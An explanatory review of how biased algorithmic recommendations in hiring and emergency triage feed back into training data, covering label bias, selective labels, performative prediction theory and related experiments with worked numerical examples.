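# Feedback loops between human judgement and biased algorithms in hiring and healthcare

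## How a biased recommendation can become training data

Employers, job centres and hospitals use statistical models to advise the people who make decisions about applicants, job seekers and patients. For example, a recruiter sees a ranked list of candidates, and a triage nurse, who judges how urgently each arriving patient needs care, sees a suggested level of urgency. Developers build these models from records of earlier cases, and once a model is in use, the cases it advised on are added to those records. A feedback loop exists when a model's output changes decisions or outcomes that someone later uses to train or judge a model, so a bias in the first model can pass into the second.

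Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, called the process "naturally cyclic" because decisions influenced by models affect the world from which later data are collected. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) applied the idea to recruitment and warned of a "runaway feedback loop", in which a biased hiring tool generates more biased data for its own retraining. A recital of the EU's later AI Act, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describes feedback loops as cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Whether bias keeps growing in such a loop depends on what one version of a model passes to the next.

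### One applicant and one patient

The loop begins when a model trained on past records makes a recommendation that assists a person's decision. The outcome of that decision becomes a new record, which is then used to retrain the model. LinkedIn's Qualified Applicant, a model the company presented in 2020, illustrates how these stages can connect. According to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn details AI tool that better matches jobs to candidates*, it estimated the probability of a "positive recruiter action", such as opening an applicant's profile, sending a message or offering an interview. Its training data came from recruiters' responses to earlier applicants.

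Suppose the estimate for this woman is too low, so she ranks far down the list and the recruiter, who works from the top, never reaches her. If the recruiter replies to people who applied after her, LinkedIn's software could label her application a negative example after 14 days without a reply. LinkedIn generated labels daily and retrained its global model every few weeks, so an application that nobody had read could soon be used to train the next version.

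That record does not distinguish candidates who were read and rejected from those who were never seen. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on recruitment AI, includes this problem among the field's persistent gaps, noting that labels taken from behaviour mix up exposure, preference and qualification. The LinkedIn case documents a mechanism that could create a feedback loop, but it is not evidence that the mechanism disadvantaged women. Newer products have similar mechanisms. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, an AI agent on general sale since September 2025 according to ERE Weekly, adapts to each recruiter's preferences. SHRM's *LinkedIn debuts AI agent to streamline recruiting tasks* quotes the company as saying that the agent learns these preferences continuously from feedback on candidates.

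Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with stomach pain. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in use at three American departments. The software uses his age, sex, vital signs, complaint and medical problems to estimate his risk of critical care (a stay in intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. It converts these risks into a recommended level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The nurse sees the level with a short explanation and may assign a different one. The assigned level then guides his care, with urgent patients going straight to evaluation, mild cases going to a fast track, and patients at level 3 typically waiting longer. The hospital records both his level and his outcome, so a developer who retrains the software on such records is using data that the recommendation helped to shape.

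The effect on the records can be large. After the tool's introduction, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The tool may not account for the whole shift, since this is a before-and-after comparison and some of the authors work for the diagnostics company Danaher. Still, a model trained on the later levels would learn a noticeably different practice from one trained on the earlier levels.

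### Labels, ground truth and two senses of bias

A label is the recorded answer that a model is trained to predict. It can differ from the correct answer, which is called the ground truth. Triage models also differ in which label they use. Many predict later events such as admission or death, while others, including the one in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage*, predict the triage level itself. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used an American dataset whose labels are nurses' first assessments, including their mistakes, and a Korean dataset whose labels experts had later reviewed.

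Experts can also disagree about the right triage level. For *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, three senior emergency physicians rated 657 cases without seeing the triage level the nurse had assigned or the patient's outcome. They disagreed on 155, nearly a quarter, and reached a common answer only by discussion and majority vote. Outcome labels also depend partly on human judgement. Among the events in Levin and colleagues' tool, admission and surgery are clinicians' decisions, although death is independent of anyone's opinion once it has happened.

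Bias here can mean a systematic error of judgement, as when a nurse rates every patient's condition one level too mild. It can also mean systematically treating groups differently without a relevant reason, as when a ranking puts women below equally qualified men. A systematic error need not produce unequal treatment, since the nurse's error may affect all groups equally. The applicant's story concerns unequal treatment, and the patient's could involve either kind of bias.

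How far a recommendation moves a person's decision towards itself is reliance. A nurse who would have chosen level 3 unaided, sees a recommended 5 and settles on 4 has moved halfway. With no reliance at all, the recommendation leaves no trace in the decision and the loop breaks there. (In a fully automated system, with no human decider, the question does not arise.)

Retraining means fitting a new version of a model to data gathered while an earlier version was in use. Past decisions can also influence a large language model without retraining, if they are included in its prompt. When Lee and colleagues placed 40 similar past triage cases in a model's prompt, its agreement with the nurses' levels in the American data rose from 56.8% to 67.8%. If a hospital drew such examples from its current files, decisions that staff made with the model's help could influence its later recommendations.

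### Where the first bias enters

People most often attribute an algorithm's bias to past decisions, usually citing Amazon's experimental recruiting tool. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the company trained the tool on a decade of its own résumé data, and the tool came to penalise résumés containing the word "women's" and downgrade graduates of two all-women colleges. The standard explanation is that Amazon's earlier hiring had favoured men.

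Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give reasons both to take that explanation seriously and to doubt that it is the only one. They started from 1,112 applications to a master's programme, each with an admissions score between 4 and 20, and treated those scores as the truth. Then they corrupted them, adding *b* points on average to men's scores and subtracting *b* from women's, and trained models on the result. The models received numerical summaries of the application texts and no gender field. To measure bias, the researchers rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and took the average gap between the two predictions. Their theory gives

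$$\text{gap with biased labels} = \text{gap with true labels} + 2b \times 0.91.$$

The 0.91 is the change in the estimated probability that an applicant is male when only the gender cues change. A value of 1 would mean that the text reveals gender completely. So if the corrupted scores favour men by two points in all (*b* = 1), about 1.8 points of that pass into the model even when the gender field is left out.

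With uncorrupted labels, the gap was −0.64 (give or take 0.56), a tilt against men. Isley and colleagues suggest that the text summaries left out something relevant to admission that correlates with gender, and that the model used gender cues as a proxy for it. A model can therefore penalise the word "women's" even if the decisions it learned from were not prejudiced. The Amazon story alone is not enough to establish whether prejudiced decisions or missing information caused the penalty there.

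A poor proxy for the real target biases a model's recommendations even when every record is accurate. Isley and colleagues cite a healthcare algorithm that predicted future spending instead of future need. White patients on average spend more than equally sick Black patients, so even a model that predicts spending perfectly ranks Black patients too low.

Collecting more data can help when a group is underrepresented, but not when the new data carries the same biased labels. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector fails more often on women and improves when she adds more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates too low. Collecting more women's files doesn't improve it, because they come with the same human ratings. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the two problems on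 seven datasets, two of them medical images and none of them hiring records. They removed some or all of a disadvantaged group's cases from the training data, or switched its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Missing cases did less harm than the literature had led them to expect. Wrong labels did far more harm than missing cases, especially where other features revealed group membership.

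Retraining by itself adds more data but does not improve the labels. Another year of records may fix a model that had too few cases, but if the problem was the recruiters' ratings, the new records will contain more of the same kind of ratings, now made by recruiters who can see the model's advice.

### Three routes into the next model

The decision itself is often the label. A recruiter's choice is recorded as "was hired" or "was not hired", and a nurse's as "triaged as urgent" or "triaged as not urgent", so any influence the recommendation had on the choice is included in the data. If the nurse accepts a wrong triage level from the model, the file shows that the two agreed, and an evaluation against such files will count the error as a success. For this sort of reason, Zhao and Wei warn that agreement among humans is not automatically ground truth.

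When developers want a model to predict a better target than the past decision, such as job performance, they face another obstacle because that outcome is known only for people who were selected. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels. An employer has appraisals of the staff it hired but not of the applicants it rejected. If a model underrates a group and recruiters follow its recommendations, few members of that group are hired, so the employer collects little data that could correct the model.

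The decision can also change the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a hypothetical but realistic case of a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model built on data from 2015 to 2020 puts the patient's chance of survival at 9%. Doctors exclude patients below 10% from ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The patient goes without it and dies, which appears to confirm the forecast. When the model is retrained, the new data come from a period when such patients never received ECMO, so their recorded survival is even lower. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* formally characterises this kind of self-fulfilling prediction.

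Accurate recommendations can also distort training data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that a successful clinical tool changes treatment and improves outcomes. Patients whom the model correctly flagged as in danger survive because staff acted, so their warning signs look harmless in the new data. Retraining on those data can weaken the link the model had learned between those signs and danger.

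### Five loops

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback by the part of the process that a decision alters. The examples in the table are from hiring and medicine, whereas theirs come mostly from lending, college admission and online recommendation. The diabetes case builds on a hypothetical in *Natural language processing for electronic health records in anaesthesiology*.

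| Loop | What the decision alters | Example | Type of bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who appears in the next round | Women whom a firm often rejects stop applying | Representation: the data cover a group too thinly |
| Individual | The person's real qualities | A job seeker refused a training place falls behind in skill | Historical: accurate data reflect earlier unfair treatment |
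| Feature | What the file shows about the person | Doctors under-test a group for diabetes, so its files show too few cases | Measurement: the data track reality less well for a group |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns only about the skills of people it hired | Representation |
| Outcome | The result that later serves as the label | A patient dies after doctors withhold treatment because of a forecast | Measurement |

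Selective labels correspond to the model loop, and changed outcomes to the outcome loop. Decisions that serve as labels are harder to classify, because Pagan and colleagues treat the decision and the outcome as separate. The closest match is an extreme case of the outcome loop, in which the decision completely determines the recorded result. The sampling, individual and feature loops can occur alongside any of these.

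Pagan and colleagues tested how each loop affects bias by simulating a platform that recommends a video to 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left the platform, and the less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89. The individual loop drove the groups' interests further apart. The outcome loop began with an unbiased model and ended with predictions about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the feature loop, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, but the error disappeared as accurate new information came in. The model loop also reduced error, quickly for one group and slowly for the other. Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback can preserve, reinforce or reduce bias.

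These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so the benign ones should be interpreted with some caution. The feature loop corrected itself because the platform kept receiving accurate information about the group it had underestimated, whereas an employer receives no such information from the applicants it rejects.

### What closes a loop

Under Pagan and colleagues' strict definitions, there is no model loop if a case enters the training data whatever the decision was, even if the model is retrained often. There is also no outcome loop if a decision changes an outcome but nobody reuses that outcome. A biased scoring formula that its owner never updates can therefore treat women unfairly for ten years without any feedback. Its bias lasts because the formula stays the same, and the remedy is to replace it.

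A study of feedback can therefore support conclusions only about the parts of the loop it observes. Isley and colleagues observe how biased records produce a biased model, but no recruiter or admissions officer acts on its predictions. Levin and colleagues observe how triage levels and patient flow changed after a tool was introduced, but not what a later model trained on those levels would recommend. An experiment that shows recruiters a skewed ranking and counts their choices measures how much they rely on it. None of these designs can show that the whole loop amplifies bias, which requires comparing the bias in successive models, with human decisions in between. Combining separate studies provides weaker evidence, because reliance among volunteers in a laboratory may differ greatly from reliance in a crowded emergency department at night.

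## Mathematical models in which human decisions are the labels

A mathematical model can follow a whole feedback loop through successive versions of a tool, which few experiments or field records do. But the modeller has to assume how strong each link in the loop is. The easiest loop to model is the one in which the assisted decision is itself the label.

### A loop in one line of arithmetic

The numbers that follow are an illustration and come from no study. Recruiters score applicants out of 100, and when they work alone they give men 4 points more than equally qualified women. Bias here means that gap. Call the recruiters' own bias *h* and the current model's bias *b*. Recruiters who see the model's score settle on a weighted average of their own judgement and the model's, with weight *w* on the model, so *w* measures reliance. Their assisted decisions carry a bias of (1 − *w*)*h* + *wb*.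 The employer trains the next model on those decisions, and training multiplies the bias in them by a factor *a*:

$$b_{\text{next}} = a\,[(1-w)h + wb].$$

When *a* is 1, training copies the bias exactly. When *a* is below 1, some of the bias is lost. In the application texts that Isley and colleagues studied, for example, a model without a gender field picked up 0.91 of the bias in its labels. When *a* is above 1, training exaggerates the bias. This can happen, for instance, because group membership is easier to read from a file than competence, and experimenters have measured such amplification in a trained network.

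If *h* = 4, *w* = 0.5 and *a* = 1.5, the first model, which learns from unaided decisions, has a bias of 1.5 × 4 = 6. Recruiters who use it make decisions with a bias of 5, halfway between their own bias and the model's. The second model learns from those decisions and has a bias of 7.5, and the third has a bias of 8.6. Each increase is three quarters the size of the one before, so the model's bias approaches 12. The bias of assisted decisions approaches 8, twice that of unaided decisions, although the recruiters' private opinions haven't changed. Seven retrainings after the first model, the model's bias is within a point of its final value. That would take seven years for an employer that retrains once a year, and months for one that retrains every few weeks.

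The series stops because the recruiters' own judgement enters again at every round and pulls the labels back towards 4. As long as *aw* is below 1, the resting place is

$$b^{*} = \frac{a(1-w)h}{1-aw}.$$

With *a* = 1 this is *h*, so the model's bias stays at 4 however many times the employer retrains. The loop can also shrink a bias. If the employer starts with a vendor's model that has a bias of 10, retraining with *a* = 1 and *w* = 0.5 reduces the bias to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, approaching 4. Heavier reliance slows the decline. With *w* = 0.9, the bias is still above 8 after three rounds.

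If *aw* is 1 or more, the bias never settles. With *a* = 1.5 and *w* = 0.8, it goes from 6 to 8.4, 11.3 and 14.7, and keeps growing until it reaches a limit, such as a shortlist with no women.

| Training factor *a* | Reliance *w* | Long-run bias of the model | Long-run bias of assisted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
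| 1.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 24 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | grows to a ceiling | grows to a ceiling |

The long-run bias of the decisions rises steeply near the threshold. Raising reliance from 0.5 to 0.6 doubles it, so rough estimates of *a* and *w* are not much use for predicting where a real loop will end. It's also doubtful that *w* would stay constant. Recruiters might well notice that a model favours men by 16 points and start to ignore it, which would stop the bias growing earlier than the formula implies.

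### Retraining as a search for a stable point

The general theory of such loops began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Its opening example is a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks they may default, which makes default more likely.

Their main device is the distribution map. Let θ stand for the settings of a model. Then *D*(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people use the model with those settings. In the recruiting example, it is the pile of applications together with the decisions that recruiters made while looking at that model's scores. Retraining means choosing the settings with the smallest average error, or loss ℓ, on the data that the last model brought about:

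$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The developer deploys the result, collects new data and repeats. A stable point is a model that comes back unchanged from this procedure.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point, from any start, if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least total shifting needed to turn one into the other. The smoothness β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change. The convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and so how precisely the data determine the best model. The proof shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most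 εβ/γ, so when this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

The recruiters' arithmetic is a special case. A one-point change in the model's bias changes the bias in the labels by *w* points, so the sensitivity is *w*. If training minimises ½(*b* − *ay*)², where *b* is the model's bias, *y* is the bias in the labels and *a* is at least 1, then the smoothness is *a* and the convexity is 1. The condition becomes *aw* < 1. For the recruiters, *a* was 1.5 and *w* was 0.5, so *aw* was 0.75 and each step was three quarters the size of the one before.

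Beyond the threshold, retraining is not guaranteed to converge. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that always happens when the forecast is below one half and never happens otherwise. A forecast of 1 prevents the outcome, so the retrained model forecasts 0, the outcome then happens, and the forecasts keep alternating between 1 and 0. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that route planners can behave similarly. If everyone leaving a concert takes the road with the shortest predicted time, that road becomes the slow one. Distrustful recruiters could produce the same pattern. If they shift their judgement away from the model's by as much as the two differ (*w* = −1, with *a* = 1), a bias that starts at 6 alternates between 6 and 2.

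Cut-offs are a more ordinary obstacle. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can then determine whether a student gets that attention, which breaks the assumption that the data respond gradually. Shortlists and triage levels also use cut-offs, so the theorem does not automatically cover them.

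Recent work avoids this obstacle by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), stable models need not exist once εβ/γ exceeds 1, and even where they do, finding one is PPAD-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. But a mixture of all the models produced by successive retraining is nearly stable, and becomes more so with each round. The software picks one of the stored models at random for each case, and no single model would have done better on average on the data this generates. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses how to find such mixtures with few deployments, which matters when each deployment means months of decisions about real patients or applicants. It is unclear whether a hospital could defend scoring two similar patients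 with different, randomly chosen models.

### Stable points that are wrong or unfair

The results so far concern whether retraining converges. A model that has converged is consistent with the data it produces, which is a much weaker property than being correct.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from performative optimality. An optimal model has the smallest error of all models when each is judged on the data it brings about. Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and the same formulas can describe recruiters. Suppose that recruiters without a model invite 60% of male and 40% of female applicants, who are equally qualified, and that seeing a forecast above or below 50% moves their rate in the same direction by a fifth of the difference. The stable model forecasts invitation rates of 62.5% and 37.5%, which are exactly the rates that result. The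 optimal model forecasts 66.7% and 33.3%, and recruiters who see it invite 63.3% and 36.7%. It overstates the gap, but its average squared error is slightly smaller because it makes the decisions easier to predict. Both models are far from equal treatment, and the optimal one widens the gap more.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data depend only weakly on the model and the loss is strongly convex. This is reassuring if the labels are accurate, but if they are recruiters' decisions, both models are good at predicting those decisions, which may be biased.

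Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer can easily check stability by retraining on the current data and seeing whether the model stays the same. Checking optimality would require knowing how every other possible model would have performed on the data that model would have produced. An employer whose model has stopped changing therefore has evidence that it is stable, but not that it is optimal.

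Perdomo constructs a case in which a stable model performs as badly as possible. The task is to forecast a yes-or-no event with no information about individual cases. If the forecast is *p*, the event happens with probability *p* + 0.01 when *p* is at most one half, and *p* − 0.01 when it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between one half and a value just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that the event happens about as often as forecast. But the average squared error is 0.25, the largest that any forecast can produce here. Forecasting 0 every time would lower both the event's probability and the average squared error to 0.01. The example is artificial, but it shows that a model can pass a calibration test on its own data and still perform as badly as possible.

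*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) works through a case of unequal treatment that could describe an admission or hiring test. Applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those at 0.5 or above are qualified. They belong to two groups, the larger of which contains 70% of them. Everyone tries to raise their score without becoming more qualified, but members of the larger group have far more resources for it, such as money for coaching. Retraining on the inflated scores raises the pass mark from 0.5 until it settles at 0.625. The model then classifies the larger group perfectly but only 88% of the smaller group correctly. All of the errors are rejections of qualified people, and they affect nearly a quarter of the qualified members of the smaller group. Further retraining will not help them, because the pass mark is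 already the most accurate one for the population as a whole.

In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, people leave a service that predicts badly for them. The model fits the larger group better because that group has more members, so the smaller group gets larger errors and shrinks. Retraining then fits the model even more closely to the larger group. The stable point is a population that contains only the larger group. The usual remedies, such as penalising the difference in error between groups or giving more weight to badly served cases, can prevent retraining from converging.

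### When a firm can measure only agreement with people

In most of these examples, the model changes the outcome. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) adapts the theory to cases where the truth stays fixed and only the labels change. For example, a software recommendation can change a doctor's diagnosis without changing whether the patient has the disease. Bias in this model means error of judgement, and the model does not distinguish between groups of people.

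In one theoretical example, a healthcare company builds a diagnostic tool. Finding the true diagnosis for every patient would take several specialists or a long follow-up, so the company uses doctors' diagnoses as labels. In each period, the company deploys a model, doctors make diagnoses with its help, and the company trains the next model to match those diagnoses as closely as possible. It also evaluates the new model by how well it matches them. In the basic version of the theory, training is perfect, so each model exactly reproduces the previous period's assisted diagnoses.

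Whether quality rises or falls depends on one curve, which Sühr and colleagues call the collaborative characteristic function. The horizontal axis shows the quality of a model's recommendations, measured against the truth. The vertical axis shows the quality of the decisions people make when they see those recommendations. The two are equal along the 45-degree diagonal.

The loop forms a staircase on the graph. If a model's quality is, say, 70% and doctors catch some of its mistakes, the quality of their decisions might be 78%, which is the height of the curve at that point. The next model copies those decisions, so its quality is also 78%, which on the graph means moving sideways to the diagonal. Doctors then correct some of the new model's mistakes, which moves up to the curve again, perhaps to 83%, and the next model copies them in turn. The staircase ends where the curve meets the diagonal,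 because there people neither improve the recommendations nor make them worse.

Sühr and colleagues prove two propositions about this staircase. If assisted decisions are never worse than the recommendations, quality never falls from one version to the next. If they are never better, quality never rises. In both cases, quality eventually stops changing. It has an upper and a lower limit, and the firm ignores differences below some small size, so the staircase can only have a finite number of steps.

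A real curve could lie above the diagonal in some places and below it in others, so the outcome would depend on the starting point. If the curve crosses from below to above at 60%, a company that starts with a 62% model improves, while a company with equally good doctors that starts at 58% gets worse. Both would see a new model that agrees almost completely with the latest diagnoses. Sühr and colleagues stress that a firm that has reached a stable point cannot know how high up the diagonal it is without an independent measurement of the truth.

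They also drop the assumption of perfect training. If a new model is somewhat worse than the decisions it learned from, the diagonal tilts upward, and people have to add more in each round to keep quality constant. If doctors raise a 70% model to 75% but training then loses 6 points, the next model is at 69%. The factor *a* plays the same role in the recruiters' arithmetic, where the bias doubled because training added more than the recruiters' judgement could remove.

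### The knapsack experiment

To see what such a curve might look like, Sühr and colleagues chose the knapsack problem, a task that is hard for people but has a known best answer. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to pick the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. Their score was the value of their set as a percentage of the maximum possible. The researchers recruited people in the UK through the online platform Prolific, and 1,408 completed the study, which gave each person ten problems. The analysis included 1,289 of them, after the researchers excluded those who had reloaded the page or used the back button.

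Some participants worked alone, while others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from 72% to 92% of the maximum. Participants without suggestions reached about 90%. Those with the weakest model reached 89.4%, and those with the best reached 92.6%. People therefore improved on the suggestions over nearly the whole range, but the gain was 17.5 points with the weakest model and only half a point with the best, where it was no longer statistically significant. Sühr and colleagues treat this as the point where people stop improving on the model, and conclude that repeated retraining would settle at around 92%.

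The curve is quite flat, with people's answers improving by about 3 points between the weakest and the best model while the suggestions improved by about 20. When people did better than the weak models, it was mostly because they solved the problem themselves. In such a setting the loop corrects itself quickly, since a company that starts with the 72% model would collect labels of 89% quality in the first round. Weak suggestions may do some harm, as people with the 72% model scored 1.5 points lower than people with no model. That difference was not significant, although a regression in the appendix estimates the loss at 1.3 points with a standard error of 0.4.

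Some participants also submitted solutions of their own that were worse than the model's suggestion, even though the screen showed the values of both side by side. As the models improved, participants followed the suggestions more often, but those who didn't were more likely to do worse than the suggestion. If everyone had picked the better solution, the curve and the stable point would both have been higher.

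Larger bonuses made no difference to people's scores. Participants received £2 for an average of at least 70%, plus nothing, 2 pence, 10 pence or 20 pence for each point above that, depending on their group. The four groups averaged between 88.6% and 90%. The researchers varied pay only for people who saw no suggestions, so they did not test whether a larger bonus would make someone compare a suggestion more carefully with their own answer.

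The 92% figure deserves less weight than the shape of the curve. It coincides with the best model in the study, and the half-point gain, though not significant, may be real, so the true crossing may be a little higher. More importantly, Sühr and colleagues did not retrain any model on the participants' answers. To save money and avoid running the study in successive rounds, they trained all six models on optimal solutions and joined the six points with straight lines. Models trained on people's answers might make mistakes that people find convincing, so their curve could look different even at the same average quality.

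The knapsack task also differs from hiring in ways that matter for bias. Participants could see the value of each choice on the screen as they made it, while recruiters have no such measure of a candidate's quality. Nobody has prejudices about the items, but in recruitment many people may share the same error, and copying their decisions preserves it. Since the task involves no social groups, a single average describes quality completely. With people, an average can hide a decline for one group. If quality rises from 85% to 90% for nine tenths of applicants and falls from 85% to 70% for the rest, the average rises to 88%. Under the propositions, this would count as improvement. Sühr and colleagues leave to future research whether fair stable points exist and how a firm could reach one.

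### What survives when the model's influence is strong

The convergence theorem applies when people's decisions respond weakly to the model, which is hardly a safe assumption for software whose purpose is to influence decisions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the influence is strong. The starting assumption is that the average label for a case consists of two parts,

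$$\alpha f^{*} + \beta f,$$

where *f* is the current model's prediction and β is the strength of its influence (a different β from the smoothness above). The remaining part, *f*\*, is what Hardt calls the stable signal, anything in the label that does not depend on the model. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions, a standard technique known as regularisation, then gives

$$f_{\text{next}} = \frac{\alpha f^{*} + \beta f}{1+\delta}.$$

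Without the penalty, this model has the same form as the recruiter model, where *a*(1 − *w*)*h* corresponds to α*f*\* and *aw* to β. It converges only if β lies between −1 and 1. With a penalty, the condition becomes |β| < 1 + δ, so a developer can make retraining converge under any amount of influence by choosing a large enough δ. The final predictions are a scaled copy of the stable signal. Their absolute size is arbitrary, but they rank cases in the same order as *f*\*, which is the right order only if *f*\* ranks the cases correctly.

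In Hardt's example, a click on a platform depends 90% on how prominently the model displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining still ends up ranking items by quality, but slowly. With β = 0.9, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of the initial error. Where only the ranking matters, a developer can also rescale the predictions to a fixed size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the order of the stable signal from practically any starting point, however strong the positive influence is.

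In hiring, the stable signal includes not only quality, as it naturally would for an online video, but also any prejudice that people bring to every case. If recruiters consistently add 4 points for men whatever the software shows them, those points do not depend on the model, so they belong to *f*\* just as much as the applicants' qualifications do. Under the theorem, retraining would then remove biases that came from the first model but keep the recruiters' bias, ranking people by qualification plus 4 points for men. A penalty shrinks all scores alike, so it does not change the order, and a woman who is 3 points better than a man still ranks just behind him.

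The ranking can go wrong if the model's influence, β, varies between cases. In Hardt's formulas, each case without a penalty settles at its own stable signal divided by 1 − β. Two applicants with the same stable signal of 3 end up at 6 and 3.75 if β is 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second, perhaps because recruiters read the second kind of file more carefully. This difference depends on how recruiters combine the model's score with their own impression. The formulas add the two. If recruiters average them instead, and training copies the result exactly, the difference disappears.

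Three successive models, or two retrainings, are enough to calculate where a loop is heading. In the recruiting example, the bias rose from 6 to 7.5 to 8.625. The second change is 0.75 times the first, so β is 0.75, and the stable part is 7.5 − 0.75 × 6 = 3. The final bias is therefore 3 / (1 − 0.75) = 12. This calculation does not reveal the recruiters' own bias of 4, because the stable part also includes the effects of reliance and training. It also fails if people's behaviour changes in the meantime, because a change in the labels could then come from either the loop or the new behaviour.

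Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach a more pessimistic result from different assumptions. In their model, people repeatedly average their beliefs about some fact with the beliefs of those they listen to and with the output of an AI system, which trains on everyone's current beliefs. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, and bias is the distance between that belief and the average of all the evidence people had at the start. The population consists of a majority and a minority, and people in each group listen mostly to their own group.

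If the system updates too fast, almost no way of weighting the two groups in its training data improves the final belief at every level of segregation and reliance that Acemoglu and colleagues consider, though some weightings do if it updates slowly enough. When the majority is twice as large as the minority, giving it more than 80% of the weight always makes the final belief worse than it would have been without AI, and segregation makes it worse still. When reliance on the system is low, giving the minority extra weight helps at intermediate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and fails when they hardly talk to each other.

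The two theories differ mainly in whether independent information keeps arriving. Hardt's stable signal enters the labels at every round. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each person receives only one piece of evidence, at the start, so fast retraining only recirculates information the system has already shaped. A recruiter who reads every application with some care is closer to Hardt's model, while one who relies mostly on the score and colleagues' opinions is closer to Acemoglu's.

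The amount of fresh information a loop needs depends on whether the developer keeps old data. Hardt calculates this for language models that train partly on their own output. If half of each new batch comes from an independent source and the developer discards earlier batches, the distance between the model and that source halves every round, falling to less than a tenth after four rounds. If the developer keeps everything, the distance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and the same reduction takes about a hundred rounds. If training copied decisions exactly, a similar calculation would apply to a hospital where staff decided half of all cases unaided. Its models would move towards the judgement of unaided staff, including their errors.

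The proportion of independent data matters more in *LLM Biases* (2026) than in Hardt's theory. *LLM Biases* studies recommendation systems in which AI agents act for users, and finds that the long-run diversity of recommendations depends on how much of the retraining data reflects users' own preferences rather than the agents' choices. With too little data on users' own preferences, recommendations narrow to one part of the catalogue and alternatives never get discovered. In Hardt's theory a small independent share is enough, but only because every kind of case continues to appear in the data with a label, even if rarely. That assumption is plausible when the label is the recruiter's decision, since rejected applicants have one too, but it fails for selective labels such as job performance, which is observed only for people who were hired.

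## When outcomes are known only for the people selected

An employer that trains its model on job performance avoids copying recruiters' decisions directly, but its labels are selective because only the people it hired have a performance record. Hospitals have the same gap, since they have no results for tests they did not order. The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

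*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that training on selective labels changes what a model estimates. A model trained on hired staff estimates how likely an applicant with a given file is to perform well if a recruiter has also chosen to hire them, not how likely any applicant with that file is to perform well. The two probabilities differ when recruiters notice something useful that isn't in the file, such as how a candidate reasons in an interview.

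### How a higher bar can favour the group it excludes

Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that selective labels can cause a model trained on biased decisions to reverse the bias, though people usually expect it to repeat the bias. They call this bias reversal. If a hirer demands more of one group, the people hired from that group are better on average, and a model that learns from their performance rates the group more highly.

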